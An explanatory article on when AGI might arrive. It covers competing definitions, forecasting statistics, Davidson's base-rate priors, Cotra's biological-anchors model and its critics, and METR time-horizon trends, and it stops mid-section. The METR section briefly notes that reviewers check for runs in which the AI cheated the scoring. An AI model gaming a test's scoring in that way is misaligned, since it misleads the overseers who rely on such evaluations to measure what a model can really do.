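# When AGI might arrive, and who would control AI just before it

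## What a date for AGI refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, company heads and forecasters regularly name a year in which they expect it, and in 2026 their answers range from "it is already here" to well after 2050. Part of that range comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. The rest arises because people use "AGI" for different events, quote different numbers from the same forecast, or differ over whether to allow for government intervention. The gap between two people's dates therefore may not reflect how much they disagree.

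### The events people date

The researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term AGI around 2007 to distinguish systems with a wide range of abilities from "narrow" ones that can only do something like play chess, as the writer Benjamin Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*. There is no agreed threshold for what counts. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed comparing systems with skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system at the level of the 50th percentile is a "competent AGI", and one at the 90th is an "expert AGI". Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, uses the term for AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty colleagues listed ten abilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% of the human level. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans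 at most economically valuable work". Expert panels such as LEAP, which polls specialists about AI progress, use their own wordings. Some of these definitions are harder to meet than others. A system could match the median accountant, translator and programmer, and so count as a "competent AGI", but not meet OpenAI's definition because employers still preferred a good human specialist for most jobs.

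Some forecasters avoid the term AGI and predict when something else will arrive. Transformative AI, a term from the analyst Holden Karnofsky, is AI whose effects on the world are as large as those of the industrial revolution, however it works. A system that was brilliant at science and poor at most other jobs could qualify. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines "far" as a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. An automated coder is much narrower. It is an AI that a leading AI company would keep if it had to choose between losing the AI and losing all its human software engineers.

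Members of that group date several of these events, so their forecasts show how much the definition alone changes the date. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds of an automated coder by late 2029. His date for an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is what the group means by AGI, was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland gave early 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for AGI. Switching from the first milestone to the second therefore adds about a year to Kokotajlo's date and about three years to Lifland's. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his automated coder date up to mid-2028 and Lifland had moved his to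 mid-2030, and that both had made their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier.

Forecasters also disagree about how much later superintelligence would arrive. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model puts it one year after the automated coder. When Lifland changed only the rate at which AIs get better at judging which research to pursue, the gap grew to 1.75 years.

### One forecast, many years

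A careful forecast of AGI assigns a probability to each year in which it might arrive, and forecasters summarize these probabilities in several ways. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 for the expert-level milestone as an example. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The curve is lopsided because AGI cannot come much sooner than next year but can easily come decades late, and that long tail pulls the median past the most likely year. Ord also divides the probability among American presidential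 terms, and the last column comes from adding up his figures.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in it | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | 100% |

The most likely year for AGI falls in the current term, even though AGI is most likely to arrive in the next term. The mode of a forecast depends on the length of the periods being compared, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

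The median is more robust, but it is also misleading on its own. Ord remarks that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean roughly three to five. Yet the four-year term around 2030 holds only 35% of Kokotajlo's probability, so on his curve the date is nearly twice as likely to fall outside that term as inside it. Ord imagines a policy maker who understands the curve and replies that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". That reply understates how much information the curve contains, but Ord still thinks it is a much better summary than "four years".

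The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old mode with newer figures of a different kind, and so misreported how far its members had changed their minds. Some of the newer figures were model outputs with every input set to its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of the dates that the model simulates. Ord's curve gives both 2028 and 2030, depending on the statistic, so a reporter who compared the two would report a two-year delay when nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo did move later, from a median of 2028 in April 2025 to a median of December 2030.

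Forecasts with similar probabilities can also refer to different events. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). Todd gave about 25% for AI able to automate that research before 2029. Kokotajlo's 27% was for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, including AI research. To be consistent, he must give automated AI research alone at least 27%, and probably a good deal more.

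Ord's own probability distribution is broader still. He forecasts transformative AI in a demanding sense, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years away to 100, and he advises people to plan for the whole range. Although his median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, he still gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within the next five years.

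### What will happen, and what could

A date for AGI can be an estimate of when it will actually arrive, taking into account wars, laws and changes of mind, or of when it would arrive if everyone worked on it as fast as they could. On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on be of the second kind. They assume that work goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, for example. The project's members admitted that they had not thought much about the question before. Their published materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some members were explicitly assuming none. They chose the conditional version because they consider it more informative than a guess at how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

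The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows the work, but also sees a 20% chance that governments slow it enough to prevent AGI by then. The chance that AGI actually arrives by the end of 2030 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the forecaster's median for the real world is after 2030. The same person's real-world date can therefore be no earlier than their no-slowdown date. A no-slowdown forecast is also harder to score. If a treaty stopped large training runs in 2028 and no automated coder had appeared by 2030, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have held. The group's January and August figures are also not strictly comparable, because in January it described its figures as forecasts of what will happen in the world.

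### What a training run needs and leaves behind

How fast AI can technically advance depends largely on computing power and algorithms. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, known as GPUs, at one site in Texas, and called this its largest training run, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Algorithms are the methods that turn calculation into ability, and better algorithms need less calculation to reach the same ability.

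Forecasters often combine training compute and algorithmic progress into one quantity, effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. The AI Futures Project points out a weakness in this approach, because judging when two systems are at the same level requires some measure of ability. The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute determines how capable a system is.

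Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished AI. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system, so control of AI depends heavily on who has the weights. A few companies train the most capable models. The American leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google and Meta, and most of them buy their chips from Nvidia. Chinese developers were about seven months behind in August 2026, according to an index the AI Futures Project uses.

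These companies use their best models before anyone else does. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release on 7 April. OpenAI held Astra back to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. A date for AGI can therefore mean the day a company first has such a system or the day outsiders can first use it, and forecasters do not always say which they mean.

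### Whether AGI is already here

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* early in 2026 that current language models have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they first reject several common requirements. A machine doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, because no human meets those standards. It also doesn't have to work like a brain, have a body or surpass humans. They require only flexible competence across many domains, and they judge it as one would judge a person's, using three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly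 any human achieves. They argue that models have met the lower two tiers, so anyone who credits individual humans with general intelligence should credit the models too.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this confuses good test results with the ability they are supposed to indicate. They argue that "AGI" always meant reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks are weak evidence of this because they are fixed and easy to train for. They also argue that quite different processes can produce the same answer. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources, their ratings often matched, but where evidence was thin, the people withheld judgement and the models answered confidently.

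Later results have weakened part of this reply. It discounted models' proofs for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because they recombined known techniques and some of the problems were just obscure. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was still under independent scrutiny on 10 September, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps, though the test's makers warn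 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mathematical proofs do not address the observation about overconfidence.

Todd also thought in early 2026 that AGI had not arrived, for more practical reasons. Models at the time were worse than almost all humans at managing tasks that took more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Each new generation of models needs to be tested again for these weaknesses.

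Company leaders then made the same claim. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and five days later Nvidia's chief executive declared that it had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Neither man gave a definition or a test, and both run businesses that gain from the announcement. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. The term once had legal effect as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it no longer does.

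Researchers who have used the term for years still disagree about what it means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, so by that measure AGI arrived years ago. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

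Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. For hikers in the valley, "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" are clear and useful ideas, and they pack ropes for one and cameras for the other. But on the slope the haze thickens gradually, and nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. Ord sets a slightly higher bar for AGI than the *Nature* paper does, but he grants that it is already debatable whether AGI has arrived.

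Vagueness about what counts as AGI seems to do more harm when the forecast date is near. In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060, about 39 years away, so a three-year disagreement over definitions would have changed the wait by less than a tenth. By January 2026, his median was nine years away, and the same disagreement would have changed the wait by a third. When AGI may be close, "AGI by 2030" conveys little unless the speaker adds what the system must be able to do.

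But a forecast with a fixed threshold can still turn out right or wrong, even if people disagree about what AGI means. A claim that AGI has arrived in a loose sense does not settle a forecast about a strict one. Brockman's announcement neither confirms nor refutes Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030, because Kokotajlo was predicting an AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Astra's results at launch were too uneven to show that it met this standard. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical jobs at a computer's command line.

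## Early estimates from base rates and computing needs

Sceptics of near-term AGI often start with early forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". That same year I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these alongside many later failures, such as Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, had met people who concluded from this history that the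 field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so its current forecasts are probably too early as well.

### What the failed predictions show

A list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because until AGI arrives, every prediction of its date is either wrong or still open. Suppose a hundred people in 1965 had each predicted a different year from 1980 to 2079. Nearly half of them would be wrong by now and none would have been proved right yet, even if AGI then arrived in 2030, in the middle of their guesses.

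The famous failed predictions also differ in how wrong they were. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not, and claims like that should fail almost half the time. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. Minsky's prediction is harder to excuse, because he gave a narrow range and nothing was close in 1978.

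Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 95, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Such a date is convenient for predictors because it is soon enough to make their work sound important but late enough that their careers will probably be over before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala considered this only weak evidence that predictors tend to choose dates in that range. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected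 death.

Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs, was a mistake. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced it to a spreadsheet error. The main clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and described a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. The error doesn't affect the count of 34 out of 95, which doesn't depend on that division.

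Another problem with the database is that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to say so in public, as MIRI, the research institute that commissioned it, acknowledged. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. The database's six predictions from before 1980 also probably gave earlier dates, as a group, than the predictions that came later. But Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s reached about ten times as many people as had made the famous early predictions. Most of those surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so Simon and Minsky, though prominent, don't seem to have been typical.

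The record of past predictions justifies distrusting a confident, narrow range from one eminent person, but it is weak evidence that the whole field always expects AGI too soon. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a more general reason for distrust. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting when AGI will arrive has either advantage. They recommended breaking the problem into parts and building explicit models. They also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. Anyone who extrapolates from computing power to AGI assumes that grind is enough, and should argue for that assumption.

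### A probability from seventy years of failure

People have worked on AGI for decades without achieving it, which is evidence about when it might arrive, regardless of what anyone predicted. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated how much weight that evidence should get. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived, and asked what probability that person should give to AGI by some later date.

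Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first sunrise every value of that chance is equally plausible. It follows that after n sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

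If each year of AI research is a trial with an unknown chance of producing AGI, the same reasoning applies, but it has an absurd consequence. Before any research had taken place, the only record would be one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the chance of AGI in the very first year would be 50%. Davidson's main change was to choose a more sensible first-year chance, 1/N. In effect, the imaginary record now has one success in N tries. After n real years of failure it has one success in N + n tries, so the chance of failure in the following year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The year after that it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of no success in the next m years is

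(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1).

From 1956 to the end of 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI in Davidson's strict sense, and 14 more remain until the end of 2040. With N = 300, the chance of no AGI by then is 369/383, or 96.3%, so the chance of AGI is 3.7%. The table gives the result for other values of N. It also shows what chance the same person would have given AGI in 1956 of arriving within the first 14 years, and the result for 2040 if serious research began only in 2000.

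| Chance in first year | First 14 years, seen from 1956 | 2027–2040, counting from 1956 | 2027–2040, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 1/100 | 12.4% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 93.3% | 16.5% | 34.1% |

At N = 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of AGI in a 14-year period only from 4.5% to 3.7%. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries has learned little from seventy years without it. Under Laplace's rule, the chance drops much further, from 93.3% to 16.5%, but only because it starts so high. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against getting it soon. If this method gives someone a very low probability, it is mostly because, before anyone had tried to build AGI, they would have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years.

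The choice of N therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest to justify. Davidson looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and asked what first-year chance of success would suit such cases in general. He favoured values from 1/1000 to 1/100 and thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 hard to defend. Those limits give a 0.5% and a 10.5% chance of AGI by 2040. The chance of success within the first N years is about one half, so choosing 300 amounts to saying that a reasonable person in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI by about 2256.

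The starting year matters less, except when N is small. A late start excludes most of the recorded failures, and those failures substantially affect the estimate only if early success was a real possibility.

Instead of a calendar year, a trial could be a fixed percentage increase in total research, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems. If compute doubled twice a year and each doubling were a trial, the next 14 years would contain 28 trials. Because Davidson expected research and compute to grow quickly, these definitions gave higher estimates. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. With a high first-trial chance and a start in 2000, these estimates rose to 12%, 25% and 28%. He then weighted the versions by intuition, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20%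 by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that guide called the framework useless because "the first trial" does not pick out any clear event, so it can't have a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials. Davidson had anticipated something like this objection. He saw the formula as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, not as a literal description of research as independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and he thought a different formula with similar inputs would give similar answers. This answers the worry about independent trials, but the choice of N is still as subjective as the commenter suspected.

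The method also leaves out what AI can do. The person in isolation would give the same 3.7% whether the best AI of 2026 played weak chess or proved theorems. Davidson left this out deliberately because he wanted a prior, a probability to start from before looking at other evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI progress seen so far is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. That multiplies the odds by ten, so 3.7% becomes about 28% and 7.7% becomes about 45%. Most of the disagreement over dates is about the size of that multiplier, which can't be worked out from base rates.

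### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had already tried to use more of the evidence. The foundation had about $20 billion and was probably the largest funder of AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so its view of timelines affected what others could work on. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would make economic growth about ten times faster (AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021). It estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford that much. Cotra warned that many of the report's inputs were still in flux.

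Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train AGI, so Cotra took a range of estimates, or "anchors", from biology. The lowest is roughly the amount of calculation one human brain does between birth and adulthood. The highest is the amount done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors and their contemporaries, on the assumption that a search as long as evolution's would find intelligence again. For estimates in between, she considered a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a network and the amount of data it needs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train.

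The compute needed for training also depends on how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learned by running whole projects might have to wait weeks for it and would need far more computation each time. Cotra considered waits from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she then spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This gave her a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

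She then forecast the available compute from three trends: cheaper chips, better algorithms and growing budgets for the largest training runs. Multiplying their effects gives the growth in effective compute. For each future year, the model gives the probability that someone could by then afford the compute needed to train transformative AI.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. As a simplified example, suppose a transformative model needed a trillion times as much effective compute, and that effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Closing the gap would take about 22 years, until about 2042. Cotra's actual model gave a later median, in the early 2050s, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow once training runs became very expensive. She did not attempt to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", so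 her forecast assumes no slowdown from such events.

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to 2040. She now gave a 10% chance by about 2026 instead of 2032, 35% by 2036, and 60% by about 2050 instead of 2064. Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AIs could then quickly develop the remaining abilities. For example, if people would need another ten years to develop an AI scientist, AIs that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

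She had also come to think that the first such systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Developers could therefore train them on tasks with quick feedback, which lowers the estimated compute. But fewer companies than she had expected were selling useful products built on language models by then, which was some evidence for a later date.

In Cotra's new estimates, the probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one a year in the 2040s. A commenter thought this drop was too steep. Cotra replied that spending could not keep growing at its current pace for decades. If the spending boom did not produce transformative AI, she argued, growth in compute would slow and the chance of a breakthrough each year would fall. But she agreed that she might change the numbers on reflection.

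### The argument over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that this whole approach was unsound. The energy a bird uses is a poor guide to when someone will build a plane, even though both fly. Brains and computer chips also use calculation in very different ways, so he thought the amount of calculation in a brain, or in evolution, gives no useful estimate of what an AI needs. He also argued that combining several guesses about something nobody understands how to build doesn't produce knowledge.

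The evolutionary anchor is the best example for critics of the Bio Anchors forecast. Most of the computation it counts comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, because there are so many of them. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replied that this hardly affects the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that learns from tasks of hours to days, also leaves the forecast nearly unchanged. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that this is not reassuring. If an economic forecast gave a 10% chance each to an outlandish catastrophe and an outlandish windfall, the two might cancel out, but a reader would still wonder about the judgement behind the other 80%.

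The nematodes are a good reason to doubt that Cotra's range of estimates had much to do with the compute AI needs. But when effective compute grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated requirement moves the date only a little. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the estimate, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the date is about five years later. At the faster growth that occurred, it is about three years later.

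Yudkowsky also expected new methods to invalidate the calculation. AI had moved from hand-written rules to the tree searches of chess computers and then to deep learning, as Alexander put it in 2022, and another such change could come at any time. Cotra's trend for better algorithms covers gradual improvement but not a change of that size. Yudkowsky inferred that AI would probably arrive sooner than she thought, because either deep learning would get there quickly or researchers would have decades to find something better. He added that forecasters always seem to put AI about thirty years away, and that Cotra's first median was suspiciously close to that. Her 2022 median was 18 years away, which is open to the same suspicion because it fits Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

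People disagree about whether such a change has since happened. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* counts one, test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. From about 2024, this improved models a good deal without the usual growth in training compute, the only kind Cotra tracked. The post estimates that training compute grew at most about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with about a hundredfold between earlier generations. A commenter countered that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits the gain. Alexander considers test-time compute a noticeable change in the trend, but too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

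In 2022, researchers found that models do best with much more data for their size than people had thought. This finding, known as the Chinchilla result, exposed another hidden assumption in Cotra's method. The method fixes the network at roughly the size of a brain, so a need for more data means more compute and a later date. Commenters on her update thought this was backwards, because the old way of training still worked and finding a better one should bring AI closer. It does bring a given level of ability closer. It implies a delay only if AI must be the size of a brain and must be trained with the best amount of data for that size.

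### Why the median came out too late

Cotra's forecast also used too low a growth rate for effective compute. In 2023 Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

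Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. The two were nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but they had algorithms improving by 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. In the example of a trillion-fold gap, growth of 3.6-fold a year takes 22 years to close it. Correcting only the algorithms estimate raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to 13 years. Correcting everything else as well shortens it to just under 12.

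Cotra had warned that this was the part she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition, which found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less calculation to match the best result of 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, about every two and a half years, because she thought that narrow tasks with clear scores would improve faster than the broad abilities a transformative system requires. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and faster at the frontier. A threefold improvement each year is a halving about every seven and a half months, so Cotra's adjustment seemed reasonable but went in the wrong direction.

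Critics had already questioned Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist noted that it rested on a single paper about image recognition, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, which turned out not to matter much. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had estimated. He also pointed out that Cotra had entered single values instead of ranges for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve, and that this made the final distribution too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

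David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a subtler problem with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than a brain, give or take a factor of ten. But she based this largely on how human technology compares with nature in general, using examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040. At Cotra's own rate of improvement, algorithms become about 250 times more efficient in twenty years, which is nearly as much as the entire estimated gap. So the starting point of her trend could easily have been a couple of decades off in either direction.

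Some critics doubt that one bad input explains the miss. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that when Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. With so many adjustable inputs, such a model can yield a wide range of dates, and it is easy to identify in hindsight which input to correct. Yudkowsky went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, blaming the foundation for letting badly founded timelines guide its funding and for promoting them over views he considered saner.

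Crox's correction is still useful because he replaced guesses with measurements and got a plausible date without changing the model's structure. But he could check only half of the model, because people can measure how much effective compute has grown but don't yet know how much AGI needs. The resulting date of 2030 matches current opinion, but that doesn't confirm the model's estimate of what AGI needs, since current opinion could be wrong too.

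### What survives in 2026

Few people would now use either report to pick a date. Even AGI in 2030 would not refute Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036, because he meant it for someone who knew nothing about recent AI. The estimate is still useful as a check on overconfidence in both directions. Giving AGI a 60% chance by 2040 requires strong evidence from AI itself, and giving it 0.1% requires more than the fact that it hasn't happened yet. Cotra's original median looks about twenty years too late compared with most current forecasts, which Alexander put between the late 2020s and the 2040s in February 2026. Those forecasts also do not fit the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was about three years away and Lifland's about seven.

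Cotra's framework has lasted better than her numbers. An early reader of her draft compared the framework to a climate model, because people who disagreed about the causes could still enter their own assumptions. Someone who thought data would run short before compute, for example, could raise the compute requirement and make it fall more slowly. Kokotajlo kept the comparison between available and required compute but replaced the estimates from biology with his own. His group's later AI Futures Model also measures progress in effective compute, and it uses the tasks AI can already do to estimate how much more is needed.

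## Extrapolating measured ability

Cotra had to guess how much computing power AGI would need. Forecasters can now measure how hard a task AI can do and extend the trend. The measure they use most is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

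### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it often uses an expert's estimate.

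The AI then gets a set of software tools and tries each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose k is 1 and h is 27 hours. The chance of success on a 6.75-hour task is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so this AI's 80% horizon is 6.75 hours.

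A horizon of 27 hours describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every 27-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well would be faster.

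### Extending the trend to a year of work

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Over the next 20 months it rose to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The latest rate is a little faster.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this growth would take about 22 months, so AI would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2028. The table shows how far this date moves when one assumption changes. The last row uses the 80% horizon from the example above.

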